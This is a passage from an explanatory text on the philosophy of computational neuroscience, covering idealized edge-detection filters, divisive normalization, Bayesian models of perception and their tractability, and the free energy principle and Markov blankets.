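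Kirchhoff argues in *Author's Reply to Frances Egan* that this cannot be literally true, because the formula contains three idealizations. It treats incoming light as a continuous, noise-free function, sums over an infinite area, and takes derivatives with infinite precision. No population of neurons can do these things. Kirchhoff adds that no physical computer can either, because it cannot store an entire Gaussian or take an exact derivative, though it can approximate the result to any chosen precision. He compares the function to the ideal gas law, which physicists use without believing that real molecules exert no force on one another. On his view, neuroscientists may model cells as if they computed the function, but should not attribute the function to the cells.

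The philosopher Frances Egan accepts that the mathematical description is idealized but denies that it must therefore be read nonliterally. In *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, she argues that a computational model describes a real property of the brain, its causal organization. The modeller matches physical states, such as patterns of firing, to the inputs and outputs of a function. The description is correct if the state matched to an input reliably causes the state matched to the right output. Because of noise, the description is only approximately true, and scientists may revise it in light of evidence about behaviour and neural circuits. She adds that if idealization alone showed that brains do not compute, it would also show that laptops do not. Kirchhoff replies that a system does not compute a function merely because it can be interpreted as computing it. Their disagreement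 extends to computation in general.

Kirchhoff is right about the exact function, but the infinite area matters very little. Cutting the Gaussian off at four standard deviations discards about 0.03 percent of its weight. The choice of function is a better reason for caution. Marr and Hildreth noted that subtracting a wide Gaussian from a narrower one gives almost the same filter, and the two would be hard to tell apart in recordings from noisy cells. Such recordings support the claim that a cell's field has a centre and an opposing surround of roughly these sizes, but not the choice of the Laplacian over similar filters.

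The argument from idealization does not help decide whether Marr and Hildreth were right about vision, since it would apply equally to a correct or an incorrect theory of edge detection. Olshausen observed in 2005 that, despite much effort in computer vision, nobody had detected even the simple outline of an object with a filter like those in models of simple and complex cells. If he was right, the cells may be doing something other than finding edges, even if their receptive fields closely resemble edge detectors.

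### Dividing by the pool

A filter does not explain two common findings, even with a threshold added. First, a V1 cell's response levels off as the contrast of a grating increases. It levels off at a lower firing rate when the grating is at an angle the cell responds to weakly, so the cell cannot simply have reached its maximum rate. Second, a grating at right angles to the preferred one evokes no response alone but weakens the response to the preferred grating when the two are overlaid.

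In 1992 David Heeger explained both with one equation, now called normalization:

R = D²/(σ² + ΣD²)

Here R is the cell's response as a fraction of its maximum, D is its drive (the output of its filter), and ΣD² is the sum of the squared drives of a pool of cells with many preferred angles. The constant σ prevents division by zero and determines how much drive the cells need before their responses level off. With D = 10, σ = 10 and a pool sum of 100, R is 100/(100 + 100) = 0.5. If a second grating, the mask, adds 300 to the pool sum without changing D, R falls to 100/(100 + 400) = 0.2.

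The table adds a second cell that the grating drives half as strongly. Both cells divide by the same total, and the second cell contributes too little to the pool to matter.

| Stimulus | Pool sum | First cell | Second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grating | 100 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| Grating with mask | 400 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Grating at twice the contrast | 400 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Grating at ten times the contrast | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.25 |

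The second cell levels off at a quarter of the rate it could reach with a better stimulus. The first cell's response is four times the second's in every row, so the ratio of their responses indicates the angle of the grating at any contrast.

The equation also implies that a grating that excites a cell on its own can reduce the cell's response to a grating it prefers. Suppose the preferred grating has contrast c₁, and a second grating, which drives the cell a fifth as strongly, has contrast c₂. Leaving out the squares for simplicity, R = (c₁ + 0.2c₂)/(10 + c₁ + c₂). At a contrast of 50, the preferred grating alone gives a response of 0.83 and the second alone gives 0.17, but the two together give 0.55. Physiologists have recorded this effect in V1.

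### One equation, several circuits

Carandini and Heeger later called normalization a canonical neural computation, a standard operation that nervous systems repeat in different places for different purposes. In fruit flies, one odour weakens a smell neuron's response to another, much as a mask weakens the response to a grating. In the retina, background light similarly shifts the sensitivity of light-detecting cells. Researchers have fitted similar equations to hearing and to how neurons in the monkey parietal cortex respond to the value of one reward when others are on offer.

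Different circuits produce these effects. In the fly, blocking the inhibitory transmitter GABA greatly reduces the suppression by a second odour. In V1, blocking the main type of GABA receptor leaves suppression by an overlaid grating intact. This suppression also begins almost at once, which suggests that it arises in the input from the LGN. One proposal is that the overlaid grating weakens the synapses that also carry the preferred grating's signal. Suppression from outside a cell's receptive field starts later and depends on the angle of the surrounding pattern, so it probably comes from other cortical cells. Heeger originally proposed inhibition from neighbouring V1 cells. Carandini and colleagues found it ironic that the model's supporters had since adopted a very different mechanism while keeping more or less the same arithmetic.

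The word "canonical" therefore applies to the arithmetic. Louie and Glimcher (2019) write that different systems share the algorithmic form but not the biological implementation, and *Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* (2025) likewise presents normalization as a computational-level description that various mechanisms can implement. The evidence for a shared operation is weaker than the number of successful fits suggests, because the general form of the equation has adjustable exponents, weights and constants, and many processes level off. The reversal from excitation to suppression is better evidence, because few simple alternatives would produce it.

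Using a single normalization equation for a whole visual area is an idealization. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* (2020) reports that normalization differs between the layers of V1 in spatial scale, preferred patterns and timing. Zayyad, Maunsell and MacLean (2023), in *Normalization in mouse primary visual cortex*, found that its strength also varies from cell to cell in awake mice, about as much as in cats and macaques. Song, Ruff and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal heterogeneity of normalization strength in a circuit model*, describe the circuit mechanism behind such differences as unclear and use a simulated network of spiking neurons to look for one.

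*Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex* (2021) describes a model that learned its normalization pools from recordings of macaque V1 instead of having them fixed in advance. It predicted responses to natural images better than filters with a simple nonlinearity, and came much closer to the deep neural networks that were then the best predictors. The learned pools gave more weight to cells with preferred angles similar to the normalized cell's own, which corrected Heeger's picture of a pool of cells with all preferred angles. Deep networks predict responses more accurately but do not reveal this weighting as directly.

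### Must the parts of a model match parts of the brain?

Philosophers disagree about whether an equation that fits several circuits can explain what any of them does. Craver had judged the Hodgkin–Huxley equations by the standard that a model's components must correspond to those of the mechanism. In 2011 he and David Kaplan extended this standard to require that the mathematical relations between the model's variables also correspond to causal relations between the mechanism's parts. A model may omit a great deal and still meet this standard. Kaplan applied it to the centre-and-surround filters of the retina and LGN and concluded that they describe the cells' responses without explaining them.

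Normalization has mixed results on this test. D corresponds to the input a cell receives through its synapses, which experimenters can study by recording the voltage inside the cell. The pool term has no settled counterpart. In the fly's sense of smell, it corresponds to inhibition from other neurons, and blocking that inhibition has the predicted effect. For overlaid gratings in cat V1, the correspondence Heeger proposed turned out to be wrong. By Kaplan and Craver's standard, the equation would therefore explain suppression in the fly but only describe it in the cat.

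In a 2014 paper on canonical computations, Chirimuuta rejected that conclusion. She argued that the equation instead explains why cells behave this way at all, by showing how the behavior helps them encode information. A neuron can fire only so fast, so a cell that responded in proportion to contrast would either saturate at high contrast or barely respond at low contrast. Dividing by the pool's activity avoids both problems. Leaving out the circuit is an advantage for this explanation, because different circuits can provide the same benefit.

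Her account fits the retina best. Light levels vary by a factor of about ten billion between an overcast night and a sunny day, and the cells that detect light shift their range to be most sensitive near the current background, as we would expect if the division exists to keep them useful. The case is weaker in V1 because theorists have proposed several benefits there, including a wider range, a steadier indication of angle and less redundancy between cells. Showing that an operation would have these benefits does not show that any of them is why it exists.

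Arnon Levy and William Bechtel defended explanation by omission in 2013 on different grounds. They agreed that explanations in biology describe mechanisms, but argued that an explanation can leave out what the components are made of and keep only how they connect, if the pattern of connections produces the effect. This argument suits the fly's compass, which would hold a bump of activity whatever its cells were made of. It suits normalization less well, because the same equation fits two differently organized mechanisms, a pool that inhibits a cell and a synapse that two signals exhaust. The equation leaves out the connections as well as the components, so Levy and Bechtel's argument supports a particular circuit model of normalization more than it supports the equation.

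The normalization equation is a good guide to how responses change with the image, since contrast and masks enter directly into D and the pool, but it does not specify the effects of changing the tissue. Researchers have linked altered normalization to epilepsy and schizophrenia. A drug that strengthened inhibition might restore normalization in a circuit like the fly's but do little for suppression that begins at the synapses from the LGN.

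## The brain as a Bayesian reasoner

Bayesian models start with the purpose of a computation, whereas theorists fitted the normalization equation to recordings before asking what the operation is for. Many different scenes could produce the same pattern of light in the eye, and nerve signals are noisy, so the brain has to settle on an interpretation without being certain of it. In the nineteenth century, Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that perception is an unconscious inference from sensations to their causes. Bayesian models express this idea using Bayes' rule from probability theory.

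Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H in the light of evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of H before the evidence arrives. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if H were true. Dividing by P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, makes the probabilities of all rival hypotheses add up to 1. The result, P(H | E), is the posterior.

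A picture of a shaded disc that is bright at the top could show a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. If bumps and dents are equally common and light comes from above 90 percent of the time, the likelihood of a bright top is 0.9 for a bump and 0.1 for a dent, so the posterior probability of a bump is (0.9 × 0.5)/(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9. People do see such a disc as a bump, and they see a dent when the picture is upside down.

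An ideal observer is an imaginary reasoner that applies Bayes' rule to all available evidence and then picks the answer with the best expected result. The best answer depends on the priors, the likelihoods and the loss from each kind of mistake, so a modeller has to specify all three before calling any behaviour optimal.

### Sight and touch

Suppose that someone judges the height of a ridge by looking at it and feeling it at the same time. Each sense gives an estimate with a random error. If the errors are independent and follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) curves, and all heights are equally probable beforehand, the ideal observer takes a weighted average of the two estimates. The weight on vision is:

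w_V = (1/σ_V²)/(1/σ_V² + 1/σ_T²)

σ_V and σ_T are the standard deviations of the visual and touch errors. If they are 1 mm and 2 mm, then 1/σ_V² is 1 and 1/σ_T² is 0.25, so vision gets a weight of 1/1.25 = 0.8 and touch gets 0.2. If the ridge looks 53 mm tall and feels 58 mm tall, the combined estimate is 54 mm. Its variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, so its standard deviation is 0.89 mm, which is lower than the 1 mm for vision alone even though touch is twice as noisy.

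Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested this formula in 2002, in an experiment that is the main example in Colombo and Seriès's *Bayes in the Brain*. Four people saw a computer-generated ridge about 55 mm tall and felt it between finger and thumb, through devices that pushed back as a solid object would. On each trial, two ridges appeared in turn for a second each, and the person said which was taller.

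Ernst and Banks measured each sense alone to find out how noisy it was. They made vision worse in steps by scattering the dots that formed the image. The smallest difference people could reliably detect by touch was about 8.5 percent of the ridge's height. By sight it ranged from 4 percent with a clear image to 20 percent with the noisiest. Putting these figures into the formula gives vision a weight of about 0.82 for the clear image and 0.15 for the noisiest.

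When people both saw and felt a ridge, Ernst and Banks sometimes made the two heights differ by up to 6 mm. They calculated how much weight people gave each sense by finding which ridge with matching heights seemed equally tall. As the image got noisier, people gave less weight to vision and more to touch, by close to the predicted amounts. People's precision with both senses was also close to the prediction, and none of them noticed the mismatches.

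The result for precision rules out the simpler strategy of relying on sight in 80 percent of trials and on touch in the rest. That strategy would give the same average answer as the ideal observer, but with a standard deviation of at least 1.26 mm instead of 0.89 mm.

Ernst and Banks took the noise levels from the single-sense trials and did not adjust them afterwards, so the agreement is a real test of the formula, just as the calculated impulse was a real test of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations. But the formula assumes that all heights are equally probable beforehand, so the experiment provides no evidence about priors. It also assumes that the signals from both senses come from the same object. The mismatches never exceeded 11 percent, and Ernst and Banks expected that people might ignore one sense if the conflict were larger.

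### Three claims

In 2004 David Knill and Alexandre Pouget used results like these to propose the "Bayesian coding hypothesis", which holds that the brain represents information as probability distributions and computes with them. This goes well beyond what the behaviour shows, and it helps to separate three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| People behave approximately as the formula predicts | Judgements that match predictions based on separately measured noise and priors |
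| The brain represents probabilities | Neural activity that varies with uncertainty about the stimulus and affects what the animal does |
| The brain carries out Bayesian updating | Separate neural states that act as the prior and the likelihood and together produce the posterior |

Ernst and Banks's result is good evidence for the claim about behaviour in their task. It does not establish the other two claims, because a system can produce the right weights without using probabilities. Colombo and Seriès mention that it could use a look-up table. A brain that had learned from experience to rely less on vision when an image looks scattered could retrieve a suitable weight from such a table.

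The behavioural claim also fails in some tasks. In a 2018 review, Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison collected many cases in which people's perceptual decisions fall short of the ideal. For example, people gave cues the wrong weights, adjusted their decisions too little when one answer became more probable, or were more or less confident than their accuracy justified. Rahnev and Denison concluded that researchers should stop asking whether perception is optimal and instead build detailed models of observers that work across many tasks.

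A person who falls short of the ideal may still be using Bayes' rule, but with a mistaken prior. Some apparent failures also have Bayesian explanations. If you lift two objects of equal weight but different sizes, the smaller one feels heavier, although a prior that larger things weigh more should make the larger one feel heavier. A model published in 2016 accounts for this by assuming that the brain also estimates how dense the objects are. But if modellers can always revise their assumptions after seeing the data, they can make a Bayesian model fit almost anything.

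### Are the priors chosen to fit?

Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued in *Bayesian just-so stories in psychology and neuroscience* (2012) that modellers can alter priors, likelihoods and cost functions in so many arbitrary ways that Bayesian models are unfalsifiable.

The shaded disc illustrates the problem. The earlier calculation used a prior that light usually comes from above. A modeller could instead assume that light is equally likely to come from above or below and that bumps are nine times as common as dents. This also gives a bump a probability of 0.9, so the picture alone cannot show which prior is right. Turning the picture upside down distinguishes the two, because the lighting prior then predicts a dent and the other prior still predicts a bump. People see a dent, as the lighting prior predicts.

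The equivalent test is often harder to identify in complicated tasks. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, in *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition*, report that several probabilistic models often apply to the same task but only some match the data, and that some published fits depend on unprincipled choices made after the fact.

Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that a particular Bayesian model is as easy to falsify as any other model. The general framework is not as easy to falsify, but the same is true of evolutionary theory. They also argued that Bayesian models have no more free choices than their rivals, and that the choices are just easier to see. For example, many neural-network models of reading make common words easier to recognise in proportion to the logarithm of their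 frequency, because that fits the data. Dennis Norris's Bayesian model uses each word's frequency as its prior probability, and the logarithmic pattern follows from that.

This reply is convincing when modellers measure the prior separately, as Norris did with word counts. It is weaker as a general defence, because free choices in rival theories are no reason to believe a particular prior.

Griffiths and colleagues also wrote that a Bayesian model is meant to describe the problem people are solving and its best solution, much as aerodynamics explains the shape of a bird's wing without describing bones or muscles. They said most such models make no direct claims about mental processes. Critics find this too modest. Jones and Love (2011) compared explanation from rational principles alone with behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside. The comparison fits Skinner's version of the reflex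 best, since he too claimed only a relation between inputs and outputs.

### How neurons might represent probabilities

A brain cannot store a separate probability for every possible height, because there are infinitely many. Rescorla points out in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* that it would not need to. For example, the mean and variance completely determine a Gaussian curve, and neurons could represent these indirectly.

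One proposal, by Wei Ji Ma, Pouget and colleagues in 2006, is the probabilistic population code. Each neuron has a preferred height, and each of its spikes counts as a vote for that height. In a simple version, the average of the votes gives the mean of the curve, and its variance is inversely proportional to the total number of spikes.

Suppose the visual neurons produce 40 spikes with an average preferred height of 53 mm, and the touch neurons produce 10 with an average of 58 mm. If the variance is 40 divided by the number of spikes, it is 1 for vision and 4 for touch, as in the earlier example. A third group of neurons that adds up the spikes has 50 spikes, with an average of 54 mm and a variance of 0.8. These are the same values the ideal observer gets, although no neuron has calculated a weight.

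Another proposal is that neurons represent probabilities by sampling. A cell's voltage at any moment stands for one possible value of a feature of the scene, such as the contrast of an edge. The voltage fluctuates, and values that are more probable given the evidence occur more often. A wider spread of voltages over time therefore represents greater uncertainty.

A clearer image should produce more spikes if the brain uses a population code, and smaller fluctuations if it uses sampling. Recordings from the visual cortex show both when contrast increases, so these broad patterns don't favor either proposal.

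Experimenters have also tested whether animals use the uncertainty in neural activity. Christopher Fetsch, Pouget and colleagues recorded from monkeys that judged their direction of movement by sight and by sensing their own motion. Neurons that combined the two signals weighted each by its reliability, as the population code predicts. In 2020 Edgar Walker, Ma and two colleagues recorded from the visual cortex of monkeys that were sorting striped patterns into categories by angle. From the activity on each trial they calculated a likelihood curve, including its width. The curve predicted the monkeys' choices better than a single best guess at the angle did, even among trials with the same true angle.

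Walker's result is the stronger evidence that the brain represents uncertainty, because it connects natural variation in a monkey's neural activity to the monkey's decisions. But the experimenters worked out the likelihood curve with their own decoding method, and the monkey's brain may use a simpler signal that varies with the curve. Neither experiment shows the brain combining a stored prior with a likelihood. Rescorla, who thinks that brains carry out Bayesian inference, wrote in 2024 that no theory of how they do it was yet well confirmed.

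### Realists and instrumentalists

Rescorla is a realist about the successful Bayesian models. He holds that priors and posteriors are real mental states, and that a prior and a sensory signal together cause a posterior, which causes the final estimate. Colombo and Seriès are instrumentalists about the current models, which they argue are useful for predicting and organising data about people's performance but do not describe mechanisms. They note that Ernst and Banks based their model on general considerations about combining information, not on facts about the circuits for sight or touch. Colombo and Seriès allow that this could change if Bayesian models start to make secure predictions about neural mechanisms as well as behaviour.

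Rescorla argues from explanatory success, as scientists do when they infer that subatomic particles exist. In one of his examples, a virtual-reality study from 2018, people tried to travel to a remembered place and tended to go too far. An older theory held that they lost track of some of the distance. The Bayesian model assumed a prior that favours slow speeds, which makes people underestimate how far they have gone. It predicted that they would overshoot more when the display gave poorer information about motion, because a prior has more influence when evidence is weak. People did overshoot more in those conditions, which the older theory did not predict.

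The philosopher Ned Block replies that a system can behave as Bayesian theory recommends without representing any probabilities. He cites an experiment on pea plants with roots divided between two pots. Both pots had the same average level of nutrients, but in one the level varied. The plants grew more roots in the steady pot when nutrients were plentiful and more in the variable pot when they were scarce, as a theory of rational risk-taking recommends. Peas have no neurons, so Block thinks evolution must have produced this behavior without representations of probability, and may have done the same for perception. Rescorla answers that nobody has produced a Bayesian model of root growth with a definite prior, let alone one that predicts several effects in detail. He would take a non-Bayesian theory of perception seriously if someone developed one that explained as much as the Bayesian ones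 do.

Rescorla also argues from how estimates change. In a 2011 study, people travelled a distance in virtual reality and then tried to reproduce it. Their answers shifted towards the average distance of that session, whether the session used short, medium or long distances. A realist can say that the brain updated its prior, but Rescorla thinks that instrumentalists have no principled explanation. Participants got no feedback after a few practice trials, so they could not have learned the change from rewards.

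Griffiths and colleagues describe a mechanism that makes this argument less decisive. It stores examples and, when a new signal arrives, averages them, giving more weight to the ones that resemble the signal. Suppose a person remembers distances of 8, 10 and 12 metres and now senses 12 metres with a standard deviation of 2. Weighting the examples by a bell-shaped curve around 12 gives an estimate of 11.0 metres. If the remembered distances are 12, 14 and 16, the same signal gives 13.0. The estimate moves towards recent experience without feedback, and the system never multiplies a prior by a likelihood.

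Rescorla could reply that the stored examples are the prior, encoded as samples, since his realism does not require any particular encoding. This position is consistent but weaker than it first seems, because it requires only that something in the brain functions as a prior, and a memory of past cases would count. To find out whether the brain uses stored examples, researchers would have to look for them, because the estimates would be the same either way.

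Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, recommend remaining agnostic about Bayesian models of the brain. They argue that the Bayesian approach is not simpler or more unifying than its alternatives, and that its empirical advantage is contentious. Williams and Drayson object to how the debate is framed. They argue that a model covering only inputs and outputs can still be true of them, and that a scientist can use a model of neural mechanisms as a tool without believing it. The realist's question of whether to believe a model is therefore separate from whether the model describes inner workings.

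### Why the small case may not scale

The ridge experiment has one unknown, the height. An ordinary scene has many, such as which objects are present, where they are and how the light falls on them. Thirty yes-or-no unknowns have about a billion combinations, and three hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. In general, P(E) in Bayes' rule is a sum over every combination. Many cases have shortcuts, and with Gaussian curves the sum reduces to a line of algebra. The question is whether any one shortcut works in every case.

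Computer scientists study Bayesian inference with Bayesian networks, diagrams that show which variables depend directly on which others. In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that no known method solves quickly in every case. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

In *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Huggins (2013) explains the proof with a logic puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether any setting of a row of on/off switches meets every condition on a list. A network can represent the switches as random variables, with one more variable that is true only when every condition holds. That variable has a nonzero probability of being true exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for inference would solve every such puzzle quickly.

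The brain would not avoid this difficulty by approximating, because Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximation is NP-hard too. The same puzzle shows why. Suppose a fast method always came within 0.4 of the right probability. We could use it to estimate the probability that the first switch is on, given that all the conditions hold. If the puzzle has a solution and the estimate is above 0.5, the true probability is above 0.1, so some solution has the switch on. If the estimate is 0.5 or lower, some solution has it off. We could set the switch accordingly and move on to the next. At the end, checking the settings against the conditions would show whether the puzzle has a solution. Even a method this rough would therefore solve the puzzle exactly.

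Methods that use random sampling run into the same difficulty, because Dagum and Luby's result also covers them, on a further assumption that computer scientists widely accept. Rescorla describes one such method, Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves step by step among the hypotheses and eventually visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. In 2018 Falk Lieder and colleagues used it to explain anchoring, people's tendency to lean towards an arbitrary number they have just seen. If the person starts from that number and takes only a few steps, the estimate stays too close to it. This also explains why time pressure makes anchoring worse. Variational inference, the approximation behind the free energy principle, doesn't solve the problem in general either.

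*Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, by Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, applies these results to models of cognition. Many of these models require finding the most probable explanation of a set of observations. It is NP-hard to find an explanation that is nearly as probable as the best one, or even one whose probability is sure to exceed some fixed value. Modellers often report that their approximate algorithms run fast and perform well, but Kwisthout and colleagues explain that this happens only for inputs on which the problem is easy. A good result in a small laboratory task therefore does not show that the method would work for cognition as a whole.

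Griffiths and colleagues, who defend Bayesian models, call the idea that people compute optimal solutions to complex tasks "simply not a viable hypothesis" and look for good approximations instead. Levy (2025), in *Approximating Bayes*, asks what it means to say that the mind approximates one computation by carrying out another, and finds problems with each of three answers. Van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues argue that intractability is also a problem for instrumentalists, who say only that people behave as if they were Bayesian. If people's answers really matched the solutions to an intractable problem, some process in their heads would still have to produce those answers.

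The theorems cover every possible network, but a brain only has to deal with the situations its owner meets. Inference is fast when the network's connections nearly form a branching tree. In 1997 Dagum and Luby found a fast way to approximate inference in networks where no variable's probabilities change too drastically with the variables it depends on. The puzzle breaks this condition because its last variable is certain to be true or false once the switches are set.

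Kwisthout and colleagues therefore ask modellers to state which restrictions make their models tractable, and to check that people's situations meet them. Researchers have done this for a Bayesian model of how people infer one another's goals. Inference in the model is hard in general when the person observed has many goals at once, but it becomes manageable if one combination of goals is much more probable than the rest. Experimenters can therefore test whether people struggle to infer someone's goals when that person has many and no combination is much more probable than the others.

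## The free energy principle and the boundary of the organism

The Bayesian models of the last section describe how a brain might interpret its senses. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has made a far more general claim, the free energy principle. He holds that anything that persists and has a certain kind of statistical boundary behaves as if its inside were inferring what lies outside. He and two colleagues proposed the principle for the brain in 2006, and researchers have since applied it to single cells, societies and the Earth's climate.

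The free energy principle relies on two tools from statistics. Variational free energy measures how badly a guess accounts for the evidence, and a Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one group of variables from another. Statisticians use both for calculation, and critics say that Friston and his colleagues have mistaken these tools for parts of nature.

### Surprisal and free energy

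The surprisal of an event is −ln P, where P is the event's probability. An event with a probability of 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6. Living things spend nearly all their time in a narrow range of conditions. A fish is usually in water, so the surprisal of finding it on land is high, whether or not the fish feels surprised. An organism that stays alive keeps its surprisal low on average.

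An organism could not easily calculate the surprisal of its own sensations. It would need P(E) from Bayes' rule, which is a sum over every possible cause. Variational free energy replaces this with a quantity that is easier to calculate. It starts from a guess, Q(H), about how probable each hypothesis is:

F = Σ Q(H) ln[Q(H)/P(E, H)]

P(E, H) is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, and Σ means adding up over the hypotheses. Because P(E, H) also equals P(H | E) × P(E), the formula splits into two parts:

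F = Σ Q(H) ln[Q(H)/P(H | E)] − ln P(E)

Free energy is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the surprisal. The divergence measures how far the guess, Q(H), is from the true posterior, P(H | E). It can't be negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 for any positive x. The negative of the divergence, Σ Q(H) ln[P(H | E)/Q(H)], is therefore at most Σ P(H | E) − Σ Q(H), which is 0 because both sums are 1. Free energy is therefore an upper bound on surprisal, and the two are equal only when the guess matches the posterior.

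In the shaded-disc example, a bright top had an overall probability of 0.5, so its surprisal was 0.69. The true posterior probability of a bump was 0.9.

| Guessed probability of a bump | Divergence from the posterior | Free energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.76 |

Someone who adjusts the guess until the free energy is as low as possible arrives at 0.9 without calculating P(E). Friston treats perception as this kind of adjustment. He treats action as another way to lower free energy, because an organism can change the evidence it receives by moving.

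### Markov blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s. A variable's Markov blanket is a set of other variables. Once we know their values, no remaining variable helps predict the first one.

Suppose that the temperature outdoors affects the temperature of a wall, which affects the temperature of a room, and that heat has no other way in. If the correlation is 0.8 between outdoors and wall and 0.8 between wall and room, then it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 between outdoors and room. Knowing the temperature outdoors therefore helps us predict the temperature of the room. It stops helping once we know the temperature of the wall. The correlation that remains with the wall's temperature fixed is:

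(0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8)/√((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.8²)) = 0/0.36 = 0

If the temperatures follow bell-shaped curves, a remaining correlation of zero means that the room and outdoor temperatures are independent given the wall's temperature, so the wall is a Markov blanket. Opening a window lets outdoor air reach the room directly. If this raised the correlation between the outdoor and room temperatures to 0.8 and left the other two correlations unchanged, the remaining correlation would be 0.16/0.36 = 0.44, and the wall would no longer be a Markov blanket.

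In Pearl's Bayesian networks, a variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2020), illustrate the last group with the knee-jerk reflex. Either a tap from a doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can make the spinal motor neurons fire. The tap and the command are independent, but if we know that the neurons fired, learning that there was no tap makes a command more likely. The tap therefore belongs to the command's Markov blanket.

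Markov blankets reduce the work of statistical inference. In another of Bruineberg and colleagues' examples, a network has 18 hidden variables, and the blanket of one of them contains only six others. A statistician can ignore the remaining eleven when updating an estimate of that variable.

### From bookkeeping to boundaries

Friston's early papers used blankets in Pearl's way. Bruineberg and colleagues date the shift away from that use to about 2012, and their main example is his 2013 paper *Life as we know it*. Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of particles that moved through a thick fluid and affected one another only at short range. He recorded which particles influenced which others electrochemically and took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside. Then he traced their blanket as though the record were a Bayesian network, and divided it into sensory states, which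 carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. When he coloured the particles accordingly, the blanket surrounded the inside like a cell membrane.

Bruineberg and colleagues object that several of these steps were choices Friston did not justify. He ignored the Newtonian forces between particles, for example, although they were part of the simulation. A surrounding layer was also to be expected, because particles that interact only at short range are connected mainly to their neighbours. They accuse him of reification because he attributed a property of the network to the soup it represented.

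In 2018 Micah Allen and Friston wrote that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket". The philosopher Jakob Hohwy argued that perception and thought all happen within the blanket, so the mind has to infer everything beyond it. Andy Clark, who had earlier argued that minds can extend into tools and notebooks, held that a creature has many blankets and that they can shift. Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein offered the blanket as a precise criterion for where the mind ends. These writers used the same mathematics to support different views of the mind's boundary, which suggests that their conclusions depended largely on their other assumptions.

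### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

Bruineberg and colleagues distinguish two ideas. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a scientist's model, used to identify which variables the scientist can ignore. A "Friston blanket" is a boundary in the world between an agent and its environment. They are instrumentalists about Pearl blankets, which they consider extremely valuable. They do not rule out Friston blankets, but argue that believing in them requires premises beyond Pearl's mathematics.

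One such premise is that some variables already count as the inside. A Markov blanket is defined relative to the variables we start from, so we can't use it to choose them. If we start from the brain's command to the leg, the blanket includes the doctor's hammer, which makes the hammer part of the patient's boundary. If we start from the spinal neurons, the brain's command and the hammer have the same status.

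Another premise is that one level of detail is the right one. Adding the tendon and the muscle's stretch sensors to the knee-jerk network would remove the hammer from the Markov blanket, because the hammer would no longer act directly on the neurons. Any cause in the blanket can always be replaced by one closer to the neurons, down to the ions at a single channel.

Anyone who believes that Friston blankets are real also has to assume that what lies inside the blanket is an agent, and that the world itself has the structure of the mathematical model. Bruineberg and colleagues call this approach "inference within a model", because part of the model is supposed to infer the rest. They contrast it with "inference with a model", in which a scientist, or perhaps a brain, uses a model to work something out. They consider inference within a model legitimate metaphysics, as long as its supporters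 state their premises.

Their article drew 35 commentaries. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argued that even if we accepted Friston blankets, they would not do what is claimed for them. *The Emperor Is Naked* (Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues, 2022) first addresses whether Friston blankets are just Pearl blankets.

Friston's side has a good reason to say that there is only one kind of Markov blanket. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2025) credits Pearl for the term and defines a blanket by the condition that inside and outside are independent given the blanket. This definition applies to any system whose variables meet the condition. But Friston did not test the condition in his simulated particle soup. He traced which particles influenced which, and that procedure is reliable only for networks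 without loops. In the soup, as in an organism, influences run in both directions. Whether tracing influences finds a real blanket in such a system is a mathematical question that does not depend on anyone's view of realism.

### When a boundary is not a blanket

In 2013 Friston expected Markov blankets to arise in any system whose parts interact only at short range. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, showed that neither the pattern of influences between parts nor the statistical condition for a blanket guarantees the other.

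A small example shows why. Suppose that a boundary variable b fluctuates at random and pushes on an inside variable x and an outside variable y, which never affect each other:

db/dt = −b + noise
dx/dt = −x + cb + noise
dy/dt = −y + cb + noise

The three noises are independent and equally strong, and c is the strength of b's push on x and y. Once the system reaches a steady state, the correlation between x and y with b fixed is c²/(4 + c²). For c = 1 that is 0.20, compared with 0.33 when b is free to vary. Knowing b removes only part of the dependence because x and y also depend on past values of b, which its present value does not fully determine. For c = 0.1 the remaining correlation is only 0.0025, so b is almost a Markov blanket when the coupling is weak.

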